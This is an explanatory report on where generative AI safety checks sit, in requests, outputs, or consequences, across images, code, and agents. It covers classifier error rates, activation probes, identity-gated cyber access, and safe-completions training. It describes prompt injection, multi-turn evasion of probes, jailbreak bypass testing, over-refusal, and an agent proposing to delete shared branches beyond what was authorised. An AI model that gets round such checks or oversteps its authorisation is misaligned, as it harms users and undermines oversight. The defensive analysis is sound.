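# Where to check generative AI: the request, the output or the consequence, in images, code and agents

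## The three checkpoints and how their errors are measured

Generative AI systems produce pictures, text and computer code from instructions. Some, called agents, also use software tools to run commands, change files and send messages on a user's behalf. Any of this can do harm, so the companies that run these systems build in automatic checks. A checkpoint is a point in a system's operation where a check can allow, block, alter or undo something. Request screening examines the model's inputs, such as the user's prompt, an uploaded file, a web page or a tool's result, before the model acts on them. Artifact screening examines the model's output, called the artifact, before it reaches the user or runs. Consequence gating limits, detects or undoes the artifact's effects.

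### One case in each medium

When someone uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks an image model to show them at a political rally, the request consists of a picture and a sentence. Some systems have mostly checked the sentence. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* that Google's image editor blocked 87.1% of edits with harmful wording and OpenAI's blocked 81.6%, but they blocked only 24.2% and 22.4%, respectively, of neutrally worded edits to harmful pictures. Both models are now old, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a check that analyses the photo and prompt together.

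Even a joint check would find nothing wrong with the rally request, because the deciding fact is whether the colleague agreed. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid the use of a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", but neither the upload nor the finished picture shows whether the person consented. Sora, a video app that closed in April 2026, required users to attest that they had consent, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), but users could lie. Artifact screening can find nudity or gore in the finished picture, but a plausible photograph of someone at a rally contains neither. *On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing* (2026) notes that even a benign edit may turn up in contexts that the subject did not authorise. In this case, the harm comes when the picture reaches the colleague's employer as news. By then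 the operator can trace the picture through its watermark or take it down.

For code, one example is a request for a network scanner, a program that tries the addresses on a network and lists the machines and services that answer. Administrators use scanners to find forgotten machines, and intruders use them to choose targets, but both would word the request alike. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates this difficulty with the prompt "find vulnerabilities in my code". Anthropic's account of the cybersecurity safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5 classes scanning publicly accessible systems as "low-risk dual use". Anthropic expects to allow many such requests but still blocks a large fraction of them, as a safety margin against worse ones.

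A reviewer who reads the finished scanner's code can also see whether it only lists services or goes on to break into them, but not who owns the addresses that the user will type in. Once the scanner runs, it contacts particular machines, and whether their owner gave permission determines if that was maintenance or reconnaissance. Both companies try to get some of this information earlier by verifying the user. OpenAI ties access to identity, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) loosens the blocking classifiers for security professionals whose organisation and work the company has reviewed.

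In the agent case, a developer asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The request is harmless and vague. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of its coding agent, describes an agent that responded with a command to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only local copies. The proposed command is more informative than the request because it names the branches it would delete. It becomes clear only afterwards whether anyone needed those branches and whether a copy survives.

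| | Request | Artifact | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Photo of a real person** | The wording and the uploaded photo, but not the subject's consent | The finished picture and any nudity or violence in it, but not its future audience | Where the picture appears, with what caption, and who objects |
| **Network scanner** | The stated purpose and perhaps a verified identity, but not the real target | What the code probes and whether it also breaks in, but not who owns the addresses | Which machines it contacts and whether their owner gave permission |
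| **"Clean up old branches"** | A vague instruction and whatever the agent reads, but not the command it will choose | The exact command and its targets, but not always whose work they hold | Which branches are gone and whether anyone can restore them |

A tool call fits this scheme awkwardly because it is an artifact the model has produced, but its wording matters only for what will happen when it runs. Action review checks an agent's proposed tool call before it runs and judges it by its predicted consequence. Anthropic instructs the reviewing model in Claude Code to give more weight to an action's real-world impact than to the command's wording. If the agent writes a script to a file and then runs the file, the reviewer has to evaluate the script. Action review is still artifact screening, because the call has not run yet and the prediction may be wrong.

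A sandbox is a confined environment that limits which files, networks and systems a program can reach. A rollback restores an earlier state. Both act on the effect itself, so neither depends on a correct forecast. A sandbox with no network connection stops a password leak even if nobody foresaw it, but it also stops every harmless task that needs the network.

Agents also pass the same checkpoints many times. The result of one tool call is input to the next step, so request screening must be repeated whenever the agent reads something. In Claude Code, a separate detector scans each tool result. If the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the detector adds a warning before passing the result on.

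### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may overstep while trying to help, misjudge what an action will affect, follow instructions that an attacker planted, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic assumes in all four cases that the user is acting in good faith. Across images, code and agents, harm can start with a user who intends it, a user who causes it unintentionally, planted instructions, or the model's own mistake or overreach.

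Users who mean harm sometimes reveal it in the prompt, and request screening can then stop the work before it starts. More careful users write the prompts a defender would write. Output screening catches them only when the output is objectionable in itself, which is true of ransomware but not of a network scanner. Checking the consequence is the most reliable way to identify users who mean harm, but it is also the latest of the three checks.

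A request check has even less to detect when the user makes an honest mistake. Suppose a person asks for a program to scan an address range that turns out to belong to another company. The person has no bad intent, and the program is exactly what they asked for. The mistake shows when the scanner reaches the wrong machines, unless an earlier check can look up who owns the addresses.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, to divert it from the user's task. The user's own prompt is harmless, so request screening helps only if it also covers web pages and tool results. Action review may still catch the attack, because the resulting tool call does not serve the user's request, and a sandbox may contain the call if it runs. But a check built for one source of harm can do poorly on another. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a safety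 classifier from Meta, which flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of the injections in AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents. It wrongly blocked about a tenth of the harmless cases in both tests.

Harm that the model adds does not appear in the request. *SafeEditor* (2025) describes a three-word prompt with no sexual terms, from which the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated a nude figure. Only a check on the picture could have caught that. With agents, the more common worry is the overeager action, a step that an agent takes to help its user but that goes beyond what the user authorised. Such an action first shows in the proposed tool call. An honest mistake may not show even there. A command to delete a test database looks the same if other people share the database and the agent doesn't know it, though a backup would still help.

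### Recall, false positives and precision

Even if a check can in principle catch a problem, we still need to measure how often it does and how often it blocks harmless cases. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a check catches, and the miss rate is one minus recall. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it blocks. When a system declines or blocks a request that the rules allow, the error is usually called over-refusal.

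Whether something is "truly harmful" is itself a judgement. In the tests reported in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a grading model judged each picture ten times, and the consensus decided whether the picture broke the rules. Recall in that test therefore measures agreement with another of the company's automatic judges.

Precision is the share of blocked cases that were truly harmful. It depends on the two rates above and also on the base rate, which is how common harmful cases are in the traffic. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the standard relation, here with *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate:

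precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose a check with 90% recall screens a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful and 999,000 are harmless.

| | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 900 | 900 |
| Harmful requests missed | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | 999 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 47% |

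Eleven of every twelve requests blocked by a check that is right about 99% of harmless requests are therefore harmless. Catching every harmful request at the same 1% false positive rate would raise precision only to about 9%, whereas cutting that rate to 0.1% would raise it almost sixfold. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, likewise concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that watches computer networks for break-ins.

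A base rate of one in a thousand may be too high. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contained indicators of suicidal thinking. These figures measure distress rather than misuse, but they give a sense of how rare the cases a check looks for can be. At a base rate of 0.01%, the precision of the better check in the table falls back to about 8%.

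Whether a check looks usable can therefore depend on the assumed base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict an AI model's harmful actions, assumes a base rate of 8% and calls a monitor informative if it misses at most a quarter of the harmful cases and reaches 70% precision. A monitor that just meets both conditions has a false positive rate of about 2.8%. If only one case in a thousand were harmful, the same monitor's precision would be below 3%.

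How much low precision matters depends on what follows a block. The false positive rate matters most to a harmless user because it is the chance of being interrupted, and a polite request to rephrase is a minor inconvenience. Precision matters to whoever acts on the flags. A company that suspended accounts based on a check with 8% precision would mostly punish innocent people. Error rates also depend on whether they are measured per call or per session. If an agent makes 200 tool calls in a session and each harmless call has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly blocked, about 18% of harmless sessions will have at least one wrong block.

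### What an adversarial test can measure

Recall is hard to measure on ordinary traffic because harmful requests are rare. At a base rate of one in ten thousand, a random sample of 10,000 requests would contain about one harmful case. Developers therefore write adversarial test sets, which are made up of cases meant to provoke violations. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, the grader judged that 22% of the 3,112 pictures broke the rules, and OpenAI warns that the figures do not represent production traffic. With harm that common, the check with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 96%, compared with 8% in the table above.

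Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, shows the drop in precision for a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse. On a test set in which about half the English messages were harmful, its detector for social engineering (tricking people into giving up codes or access) had a precision of 95.7%. If 1% of messages were harmful, precision would fall to about 18% at the same error rates. Tuzhykov's cautious estimate, which allows for the small sample, is 8.3%. A software company commissioned the study, which used only synthetic messages.

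Detectors of hijacked agents have the same problem. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and that none of the evaluations varied this share. One detector they trained ranked a random attack above a random harmless session 88% of the time, but at an attack rate of 2% it raised about twelve false alerts for every true one.

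Putting a realistic base rate into the formula fixes only part of this problem, because the false positive rate also depends on which harmless cases the testers chose. A test that contains only attacks cannot measure that rate. Abbasi and colleagues kept the attack rate at 2% and changed only the proportion of harmless sessions that resembled attacks, and precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. Yang and colleagues found that Google's editor blocked 14.0% of the benign edits in their main set, which included requests to obscure parts of harmful pictures, but 3.6% of edits to ordinary photographs. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports that detectors that read a model's internal activity had a low false positive rate on one benchmark, but not on legitimate requests about the same topics as harmful ones.

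For Claude Code, Anthropic measured the false positive rate on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and the miss rate on a separate set of 52 real overeager actions. With so few actions in that set, a single case changes the measured miss rate by almost two percentage points. Calculating precision from the two rates also requires knowing how often agents overstep in ordinary use, and Anthropic's account does not include that number.

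## The case for checking the request

Blocking a harmful request before the model starts saves computation and leaves no harmful output that could leak. Checking requests can also delay honest users less than checking outputs. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes that an input check can often run alongside the main model, whereas an output check may have to hold the answer back until the check finishes. With an agent, blocking the request also prevents every step the agent would have taken before a later check detected a problem.

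For some artifacts, a check after generation is too late. In many countries it is a crime to make a sexual image of a child, even if no one else sees it. A filter on finished images can keep such an image from the user, but only after the system has made it.

The request also comes with information about the person making it. The operator may know how old the account is, what its owner has asked before and perhaps who employs them, and the prompt may state a purpose. The artifact contains none of this. An exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) is the same program whether a bank's security team or an extortionist requested it. An operator can pass what it knows about the user to later checks, but it has to collect that information first.

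### How request screening works

The most common tool is a guard model, a classifier that scores how likely a prompt is to break the rules. Prompts that score below a threshold go to the main model, and the system refuses the rest or asks for a closer review. Lowering the threshold catches more prompts that break the rules but also flags more harmless ones, so the choice depends on which error the operator minds more. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). The weights were 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless security question.

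Running a second language model over every prompt is expensive. A probe avoids most of that cost by using numbers the main model has already computed. As a language model reads, it turns each token (a word or part of one) into a long list of numbers called activations. Developers train the probe, a small classifier, on activations from prompts labelled harmful or harmless. The simplest kind averages the activations over the whole prompt and computes

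score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the average, *w* holds a learned weight for each number in it, *b* is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job.

Averaging works badly on long prompts because one harmful sentence barely moves the average. When the team hid harmful requests among whole code repositories, the averaging probe missed 99% of them. A version that used only the highest-scoring tokens missed none, but it flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The team selected a design that averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result. It missed 3% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

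In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI describe a probe they built for the company's model, Beam. The probe has a running memory, so each token's score also reflects earlier tokens. With 64 simultaneous users, it cut the model's output by 4.8% when it shared the model's chips and by 0.6% when it had its own chip. The separate classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early Anthropic system, increased the computation needed by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported that a simple probe on Claude Sonnet 4 stopped attacks almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although both judged the request together with the answer.

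Developers also train the main model to decline harmful requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced attack tasks, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its outer screens on and 2.0% with an access level that removes those screens, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95%. The model's own training therefore accounted for nearly all the blocking on these tasks.

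Trained refusal can also depend on the user. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can apply a stricter boundary to people the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. But clever prompts can get round a model's training, which Kramár and colleagues consider too fragile to be the only defence.

A service can check uploaded images more exactly. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from images that analysts have confirmed as illegal. The service computes the hash of each upload and compares it with the list. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so services also use perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. If an upload's hash is close enough to one on the list, the service blocks the upload and reports it.

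Hash matching requires no guess about intent, and the service never needs to hold the illegal images. But it recognises only images that somebody has already found and catalogued, and it cannot check typed descriptions. Services therefore rely on classifiers and trained refusal to handle written requests for illegal images.

When an agent requests a web page, the software around it fetches the page and can run a detector over the text before it reaches the model. The software can then withhold the page, cut out the suspicious part or, as in Claude Code, add a warning. This detector does a different job from a guard model. "Delete the files in this folder" is an ordinary instruction from a developer, but an attack if it appears in a web page the developer asked the agent to summarise. The detector therefore needs the source of each piece of text as well as its content.

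### Checking the person

OpenAI and Anthropic run identity checks for security work. These checks screen requests by who sends them, since the system treats the same prompt differently once the sender is approved.

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026.

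| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Daybreak Blue** (OpenAI) | Adults and organisations | Fewer refusals on models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, for work such as malware analysis and incident response |
| **Daybreak Red** (OpenAI) | Organisations only | Fewer refusals on newer models too, including GPT-6.2 Astra; also GPT-5.6 Cyber and, with separate approval, GPT-6 Cyber |
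| **Defense Access** (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, and finding and confirming vulnerabilities |
| **Red Team Access** (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| **Specialized Access** (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, to test them |

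All three Anthropic tiers cover the same models, including Claude Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and differ in the kind of work they allow. OpenAI's tiers also differ by model; for example, Blue makes no difference on GPT-6.2 Astra.

Higher access tiers require more evidence. OpenAI asks individuals for a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Anthropic asks them for government photo identification and sometimes a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs proof such as an industry accreditation or recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. A company's own red team (staff who attack its systems to test them) must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. No one can tell from the prompt for a network scanner, or from its code, whether a test has that permission. However, Anthropic accepts a general promise that tests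 will be approved and does not check each target.

Anthropic also considers what might happen to the capability after approval. It may turn down an organisation that could be forced to hand over access, and it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

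Approval does not remove every check. In all tiers, Anthropic still forbids denial-of-service attacks, extortion and any request with a stated malicious purpose, and it normally requires members to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse. In OpenAI's coding app, users have to switch on the looser treatment. OpenAI's contract forbids organisations to share their credentials and makes them responsible for whatever happens under them. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form that these measures will not prevent all misuse.

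Someone who takes over a verified account also gets its permissions, so an identity check depends on the account's security. This helps explain why OpenAI requires hardware keys from individuals and Anthropic makes members replace their access keys at least every seven days. Identity checks can also shut out honest people who cannot prove what they do. Independent researchers, for example, cannot apply for Daybreak Red or Red Team Access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would also stop some legitimate defensive work.

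### How well guard models do

Artificial Analysis compared guard models on 7,232 prompts from three open datasets, without looking at any answers. It worked in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the models, but states that it did the analysis independently. WildGuardTest mixes synthetic and human-written prompts. ToxicChat contains real messages to a chatbot, about 7% of them toxic. XSTest pairs unsafe prompts with safe ones that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

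No model was best at everything. Some caught more unsafe prompts than others but also blocked more safe ones. The headline score, F1, combines recall with precision, so it depends on how common harmful prompts are in each dataset. Harmful prompts make up 44% of XSTest, a far larger share than in ordinary traffic. Recall and the share of safe content allowed carry over more easily to a real service.

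Alfano and colleagues measured both on CyberSecEval, an open dataset from Meta, with 1,000 requests about attack techniques and 750 harmless security requests. They compared their probe with three general language models prompted to act as classifiers. They set the thresholds beforehand on other data, so that each check would flag at most 5% of harmless sessions at the looser setting and 1% at the stricter one.

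| | Recall, looser setting | Safe requests allowed | Recall, stricter setting | Safe requests allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reflection AI's probe** | 78.7% | 94.3% | 67.6% | 98.0% |
| **GLM-5.3 Flash** | 76.7% | 96.7% | 62.2% | 99.7% |
| **Kimi K3** | 75.5% | 97.1% | 57.6% | 99.9% |
| **DeepSeek V4.1 Flash** | 74.8% | 97.7% | 52.7% | 99.9% |

Even at the looser setting, more than a fifth of the harmful requests got through every check. If one security request in a thousand were harmful, only about 1.4% of the requests the probe flagged at that setting would be harmful. For Kimi K3 at the stricter setting, the figure would be about 30%, but that estimate is based on a single wrongly flagged request out of 750.

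The probe did much better inside long agent sessions, which it was built for, catching 93.1% of harmful passages while Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. These passages include the model's own harmful steps as well as users' requests. They come from the same sources as the probe's training data, and a language model labelled them. The false positive rate again depended on which harmless sessions were tested. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 5.4% of the harmless sessions in that test set but only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another collection.

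Google's results show the same pattern for checks limited to the request. The older model Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts but 14.1% of harmless security questions. It missed 8.6% of short, direct attacks. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected also missed 8.6% of those attacks, but it wrongly flagged 6.7% of the security questions. When another model rewrote the attacks as stories, Gemini missed 20.7% and the probe missed 42.5%.

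*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, which compares 14 models on 79,331 samples, argues that recall matters most because a miss is more dangerous than a false alarm. That is reasonable for a child-safety filter but harder to defend for a general service, where harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, and Google weights false alarms more heavily than misses. The samples also all covered sensitive subjects such as violence and self-harm, so they provide little evidence of how often a guard model would interrupt ordinary users.

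### Ambiguous words and unpredictable models

Some requests can be judged on their own. Alfano and colleagues treat help with writing patches as always harmless, and help with spreading a worm or stealing credentials as always harmful. The most common objection to request screening is that the same words serve good and bad ends, and Kramár and colleagues chose to study cyber misuse partly because attackers' prompts look so much like defenders'. But only the techniques in between, such as network scanning, depend on the purpose, and identity-based access helps with those.

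Context helps too, but attackers can exploit it by beginning with innocent questions and revealing their aim only after several messages. Google's selected probe missed 26% of such conversations, about three times its miss rate on single prompts.

A prompt check must also predict what the model will do. The model might have refused anyway, so that blocking the prompt changed little, or it might add something harmful that nobody asked for, as Stable Diffusion did with the nude figure. When users mean harm, though, the prediction is often good enough. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that had got past Beam's safeguards. If every attack the probe flagged by the end of the answer counts as blocked, the success rate falls from 8.27% to 0.56%. Most of the flags came before the answer began.

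That replay probably overstates how well the probe works, because the attacker, an automated system from the security company Gray Swan, had never been run against the probe and could not adapt to it. Even so, the probe missed at least one attack for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested.

### What a proof about filters implies

Better classifiers will not remove every gap. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that some models cannot be made safe by a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model that produces harmful output in response to prompts that no such filter can tell apart from the innocent ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are messages that anyone can seal quickly but nobody can open without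 a set amount of computing.

The condition on speed fits how companies work, since a filter as large as the main model could double the cost of every request. The model in the proof is less realistic. Ball and colleagues accept that it may be contrived, but they point out that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain.

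The theorem shows that such a model and such prompts exist, but gives no error rate for ordinary traffic. A filter could miss every one of these prompts and still catch nearly all the harmful ones that people actually send. The theorem also covers only filters with no access to the model's internals, so it does not apply to probes.

It is also not a reason to move the check to the output. Under the same assumption, Ball and colleagues proved that for any model there is a similar model, and a standard of harm, for which no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The result matters only where harm is hard to recognise in the output itself, as in their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of client.

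## The case for checking what the model produced

A request does no harm until a model acts on it, and models respond to the same request differently. If a user asks how to open the lock on a neighbour's door, one model may decline and suggest calling the neighbour, while another lists the steps. A check on the request must treat both cases alike because it runs before either model answers. A check on the answer can allow the refusal and block the steps. It can also catch harm that the model added to an innocent request. The same reasoning supports image classifiers and code scanners, but researchers have compared the two kinds of check most cleanly on text answers.

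### How often request and answer disagree

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven downloadable models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on 6,000 prompts from public datasets that label each prompt malicious or benign. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged whether each of 41,944 answers complied with a malicious intent. On a sample of 1,050 answers, it agreed with two human annotators 95% and 93% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 93% of the time.

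The datasets label 53% of the prompts as malicious, but the judge found only 3.7% of the answers harmful. The two labels matched in 50.5% of cases, barely more than expected by chance. Whether a prompt led to a harmful answer also depended heavily on the model. At least one of the seven models gave a harmful answer to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18, and only one did so for 159. Blocking every prompt labelled malicious would have stopped more than 95% of the harmful answers, but only about 7% of the blocked exchanges would have been harmful.

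Nearly all the disagreements were harmful prompts that received harmless answers. The published totals imply that fewer than 70 of almost 20,000 answers to benign prompts were harmful. In this corpus, the main benefit of waiting for the answer is therefore fewer wrongly blocked requests.

The corpus probably overstates that benefit. Only 520 of the roughly 3,200 malicious prompts were plain requests for harmful help. The others came from prompt-injection collections, where "malicious" means an attempt to override a system's instructions. A model that follows one of these prompts may produce nothing worse than an off-topic reply.

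### Training on the answer instead of the request

Developers can also focus on the answer instead of the request when they train a model. In refusal training, the model learns which requests to fulfil and which to decline. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show the weakness of this approach with two prompts that ask for the same specifications for igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's older model o3 fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more suspicious, although the information would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

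OpenAI introduced their alternative, safe-completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account for general readers, the company used it for both the reasoning and chat versions of that model. In the first stage of training, the model learns from examples to choose among a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives.

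The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and receives a numerical reward for each. Two grading models read the prompt and the final answer. One gives a safety score *s*, from 0 for a severe violation of the content policy to 1 for full compliance. The other gives a helpfulness score *h*, also from 0 to 1. The reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*

Because the formula multiplies the scores, a high score on one cannot make up for a zero on the other. A complete answer to the fireworks question might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that names the relevant safety standards and lists what to ask the manufacturer might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. GPT-5 gave roughly this third answer. The helpfulness grader counts such indirect help, so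 the model can get a good reward without doing exactly what the user asked.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to judge answers by whether they would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". Previously, the test was whether the prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. An answer can now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not detailed instructions.

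To measure the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training and gave them about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained on safe-completions was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful applications, and about as safe as the other model on clearly benign and clearly malicious prompts. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored over a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale, because it offered alternatives where the other model simply refused.

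The gap between two released models, GPT-5 Thinking and o3, was larger. GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones, but the models also differed in design, training data and general ability. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled pair, safe-completions left safety on these prompts unchanged and raised helpfulness by about half a point.

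OpenAI's own models did that grading. Yuan and colleagues also hired human reviewers, who judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completions model's answers as safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completions model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. The gain in helpfulness is therefore better supported than the gain in safety.

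An independent test casts doubt on the safety of general answers that leave out operational detail. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each written in benign, ambiguous and malicious versions. The grader often judged general answers to ambiguous requests unsafe, because an overview can reveal a mechanism or a weak point. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it were judged unsafe much less often. One AI model wrote the prompts and another graded the answers, and both were also among the models tested.

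According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), a growing body of research treats safety as a property of the output. ALTSTEER's own method leaves the refusal boundary in place but makes the refusals more constructive. Training of this kind does not check the model's answers, so if the trained model still writes a harmful one, something else has to stop it.

### Reading the answer as it is written

An output classifier is a separate check that scores the model's answer and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold. Its task is easier than a prompt classifier's in one respect, because the harm is usually visible in the answer itself. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares a guard model that writes out its reasoning before each verdict with ResponseGuard, a smaller model that gives its verdict immediately. ResponseGuard did slightly better on answers and worse on prompts.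 Na suggests that written reasoning helps when a guard must work out what someone intends. But most of the difference on prompts came from tests with images, so the support for this explanation is weak.

Speed matters because chat services usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. *PGuard* (2026) points out that checking the finished text cannot protect a user who has already read it. The service can either hold back the whole answer until the check is finished or check the answer in pieces.

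*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the model's answer sentence by sentence. The system holds each new sentence in a buffer while a classifier reads the request and the answer so far. The main model writes the next sentence during this check, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. Across five test sets, the classifier caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences. It wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe answers at some point, ranging from about 4.5% to 15% by test set.

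Na reports a worse trade-off for ResponseGuard. It stopped 95% of harmful answers before they were complete and withheld 88% of the harmful text, but at that setting it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers.

Checking an output piece by piece tends to produce false alarms because each sentence gives the classifier another chance to be wrong, just as each tool call does in a long agent session. The classifier also has to judge each piece without the rest of the text, a limitation that *FreoStream* (2026) describes. For example, an answer about a poisoning may explain how the poison works before it gets to the treatment. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) presents a guard trained to forecast how harmful the likely continuations are. It can stop an answer before a harmful sentence appears, but it will sometimes stop one that would have been harmless.

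### Reading the answer together with the request

Some answers can't be judged without the question that prompted them. Three quantities and a temperature, for example, could come from a cookbook or a weapons manual. If one classifier checks requests and another checks outputs, the first may pass an ambiguous question and the second a harmless-looking answer, because neither evaluates the two together.

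Anthropic's earlier safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had this weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the replacement, an exchange classifier that scores the prompt first, then scores the answer as the model writes it, in the context of the whole conversation. Anthropic paid people to try to bypass each version, and counted a bypass as serious when one method produced detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

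| System | Serious bypasses found | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate request and output classifiers** | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
| **One exchange classifier** | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 150 | 0.038% |
| **Two exchange classifiers, the cheaper one first** | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| **Probe first, then probe and classifier together** | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 3.5 | 0.050% |

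The exchange classifier, which judges the request and the output together, had about half the other system's rate of serious bypasses. The two systems had only 15 bypasses combined, so the difference could be due to chance, and they also protected different models. The exchange classifier's refusal rate was also about half as high, so any gain in robustness did not come from blocking more ordinary traffic.

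But the exchange classifier used a larger model than the old output classifier, which raised the computation for safeguards by half. Anthropic offset this by running a small check on every exchange and a larger one only on those the first check flagged. In the final design, the first check is a probe, which passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of the two, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this design adds about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.

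The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic starting in December 2025. Anthropic calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the technical paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system flagged. Because nearly all queries are harmless, the false positive rate cannot be much higher than 0.05%. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, could still be low. If one query in 10,000 had sought forbidden weapons information, at most a fifth of the flags would have been correct.

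Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals from its first system, which had a refusal rate of 0.38%. The drop is about a third when compared with the separate classifiers in the table. All these rates apply to a narrow subject, and a classifier that also had to judge fraud, harassment and hacking would probably flag more.

### Direct comparisons of the two checkpoints

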